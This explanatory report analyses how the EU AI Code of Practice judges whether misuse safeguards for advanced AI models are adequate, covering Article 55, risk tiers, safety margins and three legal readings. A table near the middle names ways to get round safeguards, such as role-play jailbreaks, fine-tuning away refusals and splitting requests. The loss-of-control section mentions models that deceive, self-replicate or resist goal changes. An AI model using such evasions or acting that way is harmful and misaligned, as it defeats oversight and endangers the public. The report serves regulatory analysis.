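# How the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice judges whether misuse safeguards are adequate

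## The AI Act, the Code and the safeguards they cover

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its rules cover AI systems, the finished products that people and companies use. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own software. Developers of the most advanced of these models have extra duties, including reducing the risk that somebody uses a model to cause large-scale harm.

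To help developers meet those duties, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning a company that places such a model on the EU market. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. In the rest of this report, "the Code" means that chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), asks signatories for safeguards that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The drafters attached no number to those words, which could amount to a rule about procedure, a rule about results, or a rule that leaves each developer to set its own standard and defend it.

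### Which models, and what Article 55 requires

The extra duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale to the products that use the model.

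High-impact capabilities are hard to measure directly, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes a model has these capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). That is a hundred times the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a rough threshold for general-purpose models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the higher threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* put the number of companies above the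 threshold at 5 to 15 worldwide.

A company that releases a model's parameters for anyone to download is still bound by these duties. A person who modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a downloaded model (training it a little further) until it stops refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of that. The person who does it therefore does not take on the Act's duties for providers, and the company that released the model remains responsible for whether its safeguards were adequate.

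Article 55(1) lists four duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces in full. A provider must:

- (a) evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and as part of this carry out and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
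- (c) track, document and report serious incidents, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
- (d) ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

In Article 55's list, "state of the art" appears only in point (a), where it describes the protocols and tools for testing. Point (b), the general duty to reduce misuse risk, requires the provider to "mitigate" but does not specify how far. Article 55 therefore does not demand state-of-the-art safeguards. A provider could run excellent tests and honestly record that its filter is weak, which would meet much of (a) but leave (b) unmet. The Code goes further than the Act, with a recital in which signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" mean adopting at least the state of the art.

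### How the Code came about, and who signed it

Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes of practice and may invite providers to help draw them up, with support from academics, civil society and other experts. The measures on systemic risk must be proportionate to the risks and take their severity and probability into account. The same article set a deadline of 2 May 2025, which the drafters missed by about ten weeks.

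Independent experts wrote the Code, not the companies or the Commission. The AI Office appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and they published a first draft in November 2024, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Two more drafts followed before the final version. Thirteen experts worked on the three chapters, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Nine of them are responsible for the Safety and Security chapter: the chairs Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament; and the vice-chairs Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Anka Reuel and Markus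 Anderljung.

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, judged the whole Code of Practice an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, the Commission will make any later assessment itself and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

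That verdict applies to the document and doesn't extend to each company that signs it. Samwald and colleagues state in their first objective that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Under Article 55(2), providers "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard, a European technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request, is published. Only the standard brings a presumption of conformity. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other companies get, but it can still conclude that a signatory has fallen short of Article 55. The Commission's reading isn't final either, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

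The Code officially exists only in English, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter* notes beside its machine translations. EU lawyers often compare language versions when a term in a regulation is unclear, but they cannot do that for the Code's phrase "sufficiently robust".

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has the official PDF of the chapter and the list of signatories. In September 2026 the list had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It had 28 in April. Eight have since been removed, none of them a well-known model developer, and one has been added. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is on neither version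 of the list.

The four duties of Article 55(1) bind both Meta, which did not sign the Code, and OpenAI, which did, if their models carry systemic risk. A provider that doesn't follow the Code must put forward "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Signing changes who wrote the argument for adequacy that the Commission starts from.

### Four named risks, three of them about misuse

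Signatories must look for systemic risks of their own accord, starting from broad types such as risks to public health or to fundamental rights. Whatever that search turns up, they must also treat four "specified systemic risks" as present:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials;
- loss of control: people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
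- cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation: the model enables the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

The definitions of the weapons and cyber risks both refer to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", so the danger is that the model makes a person with bad intentions more capable. The definition of manipulation has no such phrase, but in the central cases the harm still comes from someone using the model to target others. (A model that manipulated its own users unprompted would also fit the definition.) Loss of control is different. Samwald and colleagues trace it to misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes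 in the model's goals, none of which requires a malicious user. A user can contribute, for example by telling a model to copy itself, but teaching a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop it from resisting legitimate ones. A judgement about misuse safeguards therefore mainly concerns three of the four risks.

### The safeguards, and why they break

The Code has no compulsory list of safeguards. Its Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of safety mitigations, several of which directly address misuse. The recitals of the 2026 amending regulation contain a similar list that also includes the detection of abuse. That list relates to a new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The table gives an example of each main kind of safeguard and the usual way to get around it.

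| Safeguard | Example | How people get round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering the training data | The developer leaves papers on making pathogens more transmissible out of the training set | Someone who has the model's parameters trains the knowledge back in, or a user supplies the papers in the prompt |
| Training the model to refuse | The model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent | A jailbreak: an input, such as a role-play, that gets the model to answer anyway. Fine-tuning can also wear the refusals away |
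| Filtering inputs and outputs | A second model reads the conversation and blocks instructions for growing a dangerous microbe | The user disguises the request or splits it into harmless-looking parts |
| Restricting access | Only vetted security firms get the version that writes working attack code | A borrowed or stolen account, or theft of the model itself |
| Monitoring use | The provider notices a customer preparing an attack and closes the account | The customer has already had some answers, and opens another account |

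No developer has shown any of these safeguards to be unbreakable, partly because testers cannot try every possible input. A jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but failing to find one shows only that a particular group, with its methods and time, did not get through. Another reason is that most safeguards leave the model's underlying ability in place. A model that refuses to explain a synthesis may still hold the knowledge, and further training can undo the refusal. Filters are separate from the model and work only while the provider runs it, so they do nothing once outsiders can download the parameters. One of the eight examples, techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", would be an exception, but no provider appears to have such a guarantee yet for a large language model in open conversation.

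The drafters plainly expected safeguards to fail sometimes. When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that allows for safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". It must also describe the limitations of its safeguards to the AI Office. Measure 5.1 names fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as pressures that safeguards must withstand, and ties the choice of safeguard to how the provider releases the model. It is therefore very hard to read "sufficiently robust" as "unbreakable", though how much failure is acceptable remains open.

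### The cycle and the calendar

The Code treats safeguards as one part of a repeated process of assessing and reducing risk. Before placing a model on the market, and again when later developments call for a fresh assessment, a signatory identifies the systemic risks and analyses each one by testing the model, working out how harm could come about and estimating its probability and severity. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable, using acceptance criteria from its own Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk. If they are, it may proceed. If they aren't, it must add safeguards, hold the model back or restrict it as necessary, and repeat the process from the start. Between full assessments, the signatory runs lighter tests and monitors the model in use. Before release it also sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining in detail why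 it considers the risks acceptable. The adequacy of a safeguard therefore depends on whether the remaining risk, with a safety margin added, falls within the signatory's criteria.

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. The AI Office promised that during that year it would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments just because they had not yet carried out all of them. It would presume good faith and work with them towards full compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model, order a recall and impose fines. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

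## Three readings of the Code

Whether a signatory's safeguards fall short depends on what kind of rule the Code sets, and the text leaves room for argument about that. Christoph Winter, who directs the Institute for Law & AI and edits a Cambridge commentary on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, has said that many of the Act's most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The Code's phrase "sufficiently robust" is at least as open. One provider might take it to mean that it must test its safeguards carefully and report the results honestly, while another might take it to mean that the safeguards have to work.

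### Three kinds of rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, provide terms for this difference. They sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in: when the firm plans, when it acts, or when its work affects other people.

A process-based rule prescribes steps or equipment, and a firm complies by using them, whatever the results. Coglianese and Lazer call this technology-based regulation. Many environmental rules, for example, require factories to install a particular pollution-control technology. But that technology may be excessive for some plants and inadequate for others, and a firm that has installed it has little reason to look for something better.

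An outcome-based rule (performance-based, in their terms) prescribes a result and leaves the method to the firm. One example is a limit on workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (Henry Papadatos, 2025) describes another from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to cover that many hours. A regulator can enforce such a rule only if it can measure the result.

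A management-based rule makes the firm identify its own hazards, choose its own controls and write them down. The best-known example is the food safety scheme HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), which the US Department of Agriculture began to require of meat and poultry processors in 1996. Inspectors used to judge meat by looking at carcasses and smelling them, which does not reveal microbes. Under HACCP, each plant analyses every stage of its production, finds the points at which it can remove or reduce a hazard, and sets its own limit for each point. It then monitors those points and corrects whatever goes wrong. No official approves the plan in advance, but a plant breaks the rules if its plan doesn't meet the department's requirements or if it ships contaminated food.

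Some management-based rules require firms to write a plan but not to carry it out. Under the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act, for example, firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must analyse that use and write a plan to reduce it, which a state-authorised planner certifies. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities still reported implementing at least some of the projects they had identified. The state designed the planning to find savings that made economic sense for the firm, so this is evidence that a duty to plan works where the firm's interests and the public's overlap. Misuse safeguards are a harder case because they mostly benefit strangers, while the provider pays to build them and annoys customers with mistaken refusals.

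The labels in this literature overlap. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Starobin, 2020), a later survey, lists both "process standards" and "mandated self-regulation" among its keywords. For the Code, the useful distinction is between firms that only have to plan, as in Massachusetts, and firms that also have to carry out their plans, as in meat plants.

Coglianese and Lazer also explain when a regulator should prefer each kind of rule. If it can easily measure the result, an outcome-based rule works. If the firms are alike and their technology is stable, it can prescribe the technology. Where neither condition holds, they see a strong theoretical case for a management-based rule. Advanced AI seems to meet neither condition. Only a handful of companies are involved, but their technology changes from month to month, and some run their models on their own servers while others publish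 the parameters. The most important result to measure, a model helping somebody carry out an attack, is rare and hard to trace. This could explain why the drafters would choose a management-based rule, though it doesn't prove that they did. A regulator can also measure something short of actual harm, for instance by hiring testers and recording how often they get past a filter.

### The case for procedure

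On the procedural reading, a signatory has done its duty once it has carried out the Code's steps properly and reported its findings to the AI Office. Much of the text supports this. Signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so they have no externally set figure to meet, and they mostly promise to describe, justify, test and report. In the Model Report alone, a signatory must describe every safety mitigation, explain how it meets Measure 5.1 and state its limitations. The signatory must also explain how it decided to go ahead and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If it relies on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method, it must be able to justify that choice to the AI Office.

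On misuse, the Code gives numbers only for days, months and samples. For example, it treats twenty business days as an appropriate period for most tests, and the most capable models generally need an updated report every six months. It does not set a maximum failure rate for filters.

The drafters were more exact about theft of the model than about misuse. Samwald and colleagues require every signatory to plan for a type of outside attacker, a group of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to one million euros. They also list specific security measures, such as encryption of at least 256 bits for stored parameters, and a signatory that departs from the list must achieve the same stated objective in another way. They set no compulsory list of measures and no minimum attacker for misuse safeguards. The same nine people were responsible for both parts, so the difference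 is unlikely to be an oversight. On the procedural reading, they deliberately set no pass mark for misuse safeguards.

Published descriptions of the chapter often focus on how a company organises itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it a "comprehensive risk management process" and a minimum standard for appropriate risk management. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *EU AI Act*, highlights guidelines in the Code of Practice as a whole for "designing compliance and audit structures", which it warns may conflict with companies' existing processes. This focus does not by itself imply that a signatory with weak safeguards complies as long as its paperwork is in order.

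One argument for taking that step mistakenly assumes that following the Code gives a company a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. Papadatos makes this claim, as does *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), but only a harmonised standard has that effect. If the claim were right, a company that completed the Code's steps would have gone most of the way to proving its case.

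The Code's treatment of company governance also fits poorly with the procedural reading. Measure 8.1, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, contains a safe harbour under which a signatory that adopts a listed set of arrangements, such as a board committee to oversee risk, counts as complying. The drafters could have done the same in Measure 5.1, but it has no safe harbour, so no set of steps makes a provider's misuse safeguards adequate by definition. Nor would good records alone meet the Act's own duty to mitigate systemic risks.

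### The case for results

On the results reading, a signatory that takes the required steps is still in breach if they don't produce the required result. Signatories commit to safeguards that "ensure the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". Before going ahead with a model whose risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, they must take measures so that the risks "are and will remain acceptable". Measure 5.1 requires robust safeguards, while the duty to test them is in an appendix. If testing and reporting were enough to comply, Measure 5.1 would add very little to that duty.

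A less obvious provision supports the same reading. A signatory can skip some of the work on a new model by comparing it with an older "safe reference model". An older model can qualify if it has been through the full assessment, the signatory has judged its risks acceptable and the AI Office has its Model Report. Even then, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The drafters evidently thought that a company could complete the process, judge the risks acceptable and still be wrong. This evidence isn't conclusive, because models released before the Code can also serve as reference models without having been through the process, and the extra condition may be there mainly for them.

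Two recitals suggest that outcomes count as well as steps. In recital (i), signatories accept that they should interpret every measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and that this is especially important because AI develops so fast. A signatory that followed the steps to the letter while its safeguards failed would therefore have a weak case. Under recital (f), if providers can show "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by other, more efficient means, those methods deserve recognition as advances in the state of the art and consideration for wider adoption. Comparing outcomes in this way would make little sense if only the steps counted. However, recital (f) does not say that a provider with good outcomes has complied, and recitals guide the reading of a text without adding duties to it.

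The missing number weakens the results reading less than it might seem to, because many legal duties require a result without setting a numerical limit. An employer has to provide safe machinery, not just write reports about it, even though no statute sets an acceptable number of injuries.

The harder problem is that the signatory sets the standard the result has to meet. Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", and the signatory makes this determination under criteria it wrote. Papadatos's view is useful evidence here because he likes the Code and gave feedback while the experts were drafting it. He holds up the aviation limit as a model for future AI regulation, which he thinks should work towards explicit thresholds for acceptable risk. This implies that he doesn't think the Code already contains them. He also accepts that regulators would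 struggle to define such thresholds for every risk today, because companies' risk management is still young.

The Act also poses a difficulty. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty by making systemic risk a flexible legal category. To enforce a result, an official would have to define what counts as failing to achieve it, and when a catastrophe may never happen, the absence of harm is little evidence of how good the safeguards were.

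A weaker version of the results reading avoids these objections. The signatory chooses the acceptable level of risk, but some levels are so high that nobody could reasonably call them acceptable, and a safeguard that leaves the risk that high is inadequate whatever the signatory has written in its documents. On this reading, the AI Office can enforce a minimum without a numerical threshold, but the signatory decides what is adequate above that minimum.

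### The case for a self-set standard

On the self-set-standard reading, each provider must decide what result is good enough, defend that choice, and achieve the result. This fits the sequence of verbs in Measure 4.1 well, in which a signatory defines measurable tiers of risk, justifies how using them keeps risk acceptable, and applies them with a safety margin. Its Framework must also describe, at a high level, the safeguards it would need once a model reaches each tier. The signatory must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market, so the standard is in writing before the release.

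Signatories then commit to implement the processes and measures in their Framework, and to reassess the Framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. For adequacy, they assess whether the measures are appropriate for the risks of their models, now and over the next year. For adherence, they assess whether they have followed the Framework, including every instance in which they did not and the reasons. These two parts roughly correspond to the two things that can put a meat plant in breach, a deficient plan and a failure in practice.

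This reading also accounts for features of the Code that are hard to explain under the other two. The Code has no pass mark because the provider sets its own. It still requires a result that a provider can fail to achieve, which a purely procedural rule would not.

Two published accounts come close to this reading. Papadatos writes that companies "must predetermine what levels of risk are acceptable" and keep risk below them. He considers this one of several improvements on earlier practice, because companies must decide beforehand which capabilities would be unacceptable, when they might otherwise have used their discretion around the time of release. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the same arrangement less enthusiastically. They say that providers choose measures they consider appropriate, or consistent with the state of the art, and have to justify the choice. They discuss this under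 the heading of self-regulation, and grant that the flexibility may help the rules keep up with the technology, but think it "invites divergent interpretations and complicates enforcement". Elsewhere in the article, though, they say that the Code demands extensive measures to prevent misuse.

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards "that are appropriate", but Gardhouse and colleagues write of measures that providers *consider* appropriate. The Code is self-regulation with a filing requirement if the provider's opinion is final, and a management-based rule in the full sense if the regulator can reject it. Coglianese and Lazer emphasise the second possibility in the 2001 working paper version of *Management-Based Regulation*, where discretion moves from the regulator to the firm but government supplies the guidelines by which it will judge the firm's management. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public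 Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe the government in such schemes as a "meta-regulator", which directs organisations to regulate themselves and keeps the power to oversee whether they do it adequately.

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter do not choose among the three readings in their public statement, which artificialintelligenceact.eu publishes alongside the text. They call the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and otherwise mostly ask the Commission to review it regularly, perhaps every two years, to keep giving guidance on how to comply as the technology changes, and to build up the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. The statement is weak evidence for any one reading. Its requests make most sense if officials will have to weigh companies' technical arguments, but officials would also need expertise to measure results. In *From Code to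 Compliance* (2025), Ema Prović of the think tank Interface sees the Code of Practice as an attempt to turn safety principles into "enforceable measures", and expects its success to depend on political will and enforcement capacity.

The most serious objection to a self-set standard is that a company that answers for missing its own target has a reason to choose an easy or vague one. Coglianese and Lazer find a similar effect in their model of how firms respond to such rules. If firms must carry out whatever plans they make, they have an incentive to hide measures that would help the public but cost them money, or not to look for them in the first place. Their remedy is to make planning compulsory and visible to the regulator. The Code does both, since signatories must write a Framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. Whether that is enough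 depends on how willing the Office is to reject a signatory's justification, and on what it would compare the justification with. Coglianese and Lazer warn that regulators face real ambiguity over what "good management" is.

A second objection is that the Code could be unfair, because an ambitious company could be in breach for missing a target that a less careful competitor never set. The companies may also have helped shape the rules as well as their own Frameworks. In June 2025, Amin Oueslati, who co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), and Paul Nemitz argued that US firms were weakening the Code. The 2026 article repeats the concern that several leading American providers had privileged access to the drafting process near its end.

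### Where the readings part

Three invented companies illustrate how the choice of reading can change whether a company complies. The first runs every test the Code calls for and reports the results candidly, but an amateur gets past its filter in an afternoon. The company has complied on the procedural reading but not on the results reading. On the self-set-standard reading, the answer depends on whether its case for release relied on the filter holding.

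The second company has an excellent filter but hardly tested it and never wrote about it. It has broken the Code's testing and reporting commitments on any reading. It could still call its safeguard adequate, but only on the results reading.

The third company promises modest protection and delivers it. It has done nothing wrong on the procedural reading. On the results reading, the AI Office can ask whether modest protection leaves too much risk, and on the self-set-standard reading, it can ask whether the company's reasons for choosing that level are sound.

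Five questions separate the readings, and the answers need not all point to the same one.

| Question | Procedure | Results | Self-set standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the acceptable level of risk? | The signatory | The signatory, but only within limits that it does not control | The signatory, which must defend its choice |
| What do "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust" demand? | A reasoned and documented choice of safeguards | Safeguards that work | Safeguards good enough for the level the signatory has defended |
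| What must adversarial tests show? | That the signatory tested competently and reported what it found | That the remaining risk really is acceptable | That the safeguards perform as the signatory's own argument assumes |
| What does a broken safeguard mean? | A reason to reassess the model | Evidence of a breach | A breach if the signatory has missed its own standard or can no longer defend it |
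| Who has the last word? | The signatory on substance, the AI Office on whether the steps are complete | The AI Office, subject to the EU courts | The AI Office, again subject to the courts, but starting from the signatory's argument |

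## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Article 55 of the AI Act does not set an acceptable level of risk. Under the Code, the company makes the first decision about what is acceptable. In Commitment 4, signatories promise to set criteria for acceptable risk, apply them to each model, and go ahead only if the model meets them.

Elsewhere in the Act, lawmakers made more of these decisions themselves. They banned some uses of AI and classed others, in areas such as employment and law enforcement, as high-risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) traces these classes to an abstract risk assessment by the EU legislator and the Commission. Providers of high-risk systems must then meet requirements that reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major AI framework has specified "acceptable risk" in measurable terms,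 so the Code's lack of a number is normal. But the Code's signatories also define the risk levels, which lawmakers did for high-risk systems.

Voluntary guidance already works in a similar way. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), which draws on guidance from the US standards agency NIST, advises organisations to identify a maximum risk tolerance and not to deploy systems that exceed it, or to retire them early. The profile also asks what criteria and assumptions an organisation used to set its tolerance. Signatories to the Code must answer much the same question, but to a regulator.

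### Tiers of risk

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory sets out in its Framework how it will decide whether risks are acceptable. For each systemic risk it defines "systemic risk tiers", which must meet three conditions:

- The signatory defines them in terms of what the model can do. It may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or estimates of risk.
- They are measurable.
- At least one of them is a tier that the model has not reached.

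A hypothetical set of risk tiers for biological weapons could have three levels. In the lowest, the model helps no more than a web search. In the middle one, it saves time for people who already have laboratory training. In the highest, it enables people without training to complete work they would otherwise fail at. The company could measure this with a human uplift study, in which testers compare the results of one group that attempts a harmless stand-in task with the model and another that attempts it without.

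Tiers could instead be based on expected harm, the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) describes that design in a paper on risk tiers, with specific safeguards for each tier. Expected harm is closer to what the public cares about, but nobody can measure it with confidence for a rare attack. A company can test capabilities before release, but capability is only part of the risk, since the same ability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download and modify.

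Each signatory decides whether the risk from a model in a given tier is acceptable, and must describe how it uses the tiers to make that decision. It could treat the highest tier as unacceptable regardless of safeguards, or accept a model in that tier if its safeguards are strong enough. For a model in the lowest tier, it may be able to argue that the model would be safe enough without any safeguards.

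The Framework must include at least one tier that the company's models have not reached, so if a new model passes every tier, the company has to add another. The Code does not require the unreached tier to be close to being reached, or to be one that the company considers unacceptable. A signatory can therefore satisfy Measure 4.1 with tiers that are all acceptable given the right safeguards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that defining an unacceptable level "sharpens the debate" and makes people decide how much risk they will accept.

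The Framework must also include forecasts, which make it a little harder for a signatory to rely on a tier that its models are far from reaching. For each risk with tiers, the signatory must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has already reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with its assumptions, and may use forecasts produced with other providers. If a company expects to take three years and gets there in six months, the AI Office will have both the forecast and the result.

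Signatories must use tiers for the four specified risks, which include all three misuse risks, even harmful manipulation, which is probably the hardest to measure. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. They must judge the overall systemic risk as well as each risk separately. The Code provides no method for adding the risk of an epidemic to the risk of a cyber-attack, so each company has to devise one.

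METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, has published a template Framework that draws mainly on the Code (METR, 2025). The template has sections on deciding whether risk is acceptable and on timelines to higher tiers, with a mix of example language and placeholders. METR warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code. A company can borrow the template's structure, but it still has to choose and defend its own tiers.

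### Estimating the risk

To apply its criteria, the signatory needs an estimate of the model's risk. Measure 3.4 requires it to estimate the probability and severity of harm using methods that are at least state of the art.

These estimates may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", so a signatory can meet Measure 3.4 without giving any numbers. Samwald and colleagues give three examples: a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a matrix of percentage ranges and ranges of damage in euros.

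Tiers can be measurable even when the risk is hard to estimate. A tier describes an ability, which a test can measure. Estimating what will happen in the world also requires knowing how many people want to carry out an attack and how competent they are. A company might establish that its model raises untrained people's success at a task from 10% to 30%, and still have almost no data on how many of them would attempt an attack.

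Numbers can also give a false impression of precision. Suppose a company puts the yearly probability of a serious cyber-attack at 1–2% and the damage at €1–5 billion. The expected damage then ranges from €10 million to €100 million a year, even though both estimates look fairly narrow. Writing "unlikely" may be more honest for someone who does not know the probability to within a factor of ten.

Describing risk in words commits a company to very little. One analyst may use "unlikely" for a 5% probability and another for 30%, so if an attack happens, it is hard to show that the estimate was wrong. Words also make the safety margin difficult to apply, because it is unclear how far below "critical" a risk must be for the gap to count as a margin.

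### The safety margin

When a signatory applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin that is appropriate for the risk. The margin has to take into account limitations, changes and uncertainties in three places:

- **What creates the risk.** The model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance because somebody connects it to better tools.
- **The assessment.** Testers may have failed to bring out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have proved inaccurate in the past.
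- **The safeguards.** People may circumvent or deactivate them, or the safeguards may fail in some other way.

The reference to past accuracy makes a company's record count to some extent. If a company declared a filter reliable last year and users bypassed it within a week, the company has a documented reason to leave a wider safety margin this time.

The Code gives no formula for the size of the safety margin and does not specify where to apply it. A company could set a stricter limit than it needs, use a pessimistic estimate of the risk, or add a second safeguard in case the first fails. It must give details of the margin in the Model Report, so it cannot simply claim to have been cautious.

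Two provisions elsewhere in the Code add to the uncertainty a company must allow for. If it searches for qualified independent evaluators and cannot appoint any, it must take their absence into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. If it relies on a comparison with an older, safe model, it must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information. The recital on the precautionary principle also supports allowing for uncertainty, since it covers risks for which scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. But the only consequence it states concerns identifying risks, so it is weak support for any particular margin.

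### The rule against proceeding

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing a model, placing it on the market or using it only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. An unfinished or inconclusive assessment is not enough.

The rule also applies when a company can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable. In either case, the company must hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risks before it proceeds. A company that fixes a hole in its filter therefore needs to make a new decision before it releases the model.

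A company that has to stop may still be able to release the model if it can make the risk acceptable, for example by offering it only to vetted customers. The rule is less strict during development than its wording suggests, because signatories need to complete the full assessment only before they place the model on the market. Until then, they rely mostly on lighter tests at "trigger points" that they choose themselves, such as a date or an amount of computing power.

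The Code does not require anyone outside the company to approve the decision. The company must state in its Framework whether, and through what process, outside actors such as governments influence the decision, but it can state that they don't. It must send the AI Office its Model Report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company has sent an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The Office can challenge the decision, but the Code does not require the company to wait for the Office's answer before releasing the model.

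A company that judges a model's risk acceptable must also state in its Model Report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and must update the report if one of them occurs. After release, it must monitor the model for information that could show the risk is unacceptable. The Signatory Taskforce, a group that the AI Office chairs to help signatories apply the Code coherently, discussed this monitoring on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office talked about how information on real-world use could complement pre-release tests.

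### One test result and two verdicts

An invented example shows how much depends on the company's own criteria. Providers A and B have models with the same dangerous capabilities and the same filter. Both Frameworks put these models in a tier where the risk is acceptable only if the filter stops nearly all attempts to get past it. Provider A lets attackers succeed in at most 0.1% of attempts, and Provider B in at most 1%. Testers get through in five of 1,000 attempts on each model, a rate of 0.5%, so the filter meets Provider B's criterion but not Provider A's.

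Provider A has to stop, since the rate is five times its limit. Provider B may proceed if it goes by the observed rate, which is half its limit.

But 1,000 attempts are only a sample, and the true rate could be higher or lower than 0.5%. Statisticians express this with a confidence interval, a range that they calculate so that at least 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate if they repeated the test many times. The upper end of the exact interval is the rate *p* at which five or fewer successes would have a probability of only 2.5%:

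P(X ≤ 5) = Σₖ₌₀⁵ C(1000, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025

Here X is the number of successful attempts, and the formula adds up the probabilities of zero to five successes. The solution is about 1.16%. The same calculation for five or more successes gives a lower end of about 0.16%.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest success rate it accepts | 0.1% | 1% |
| Verdict on the observed rate, 0.5% | Stop | Proceed |
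| Verdict on the upper end, 1.16% | Stop | Stop |

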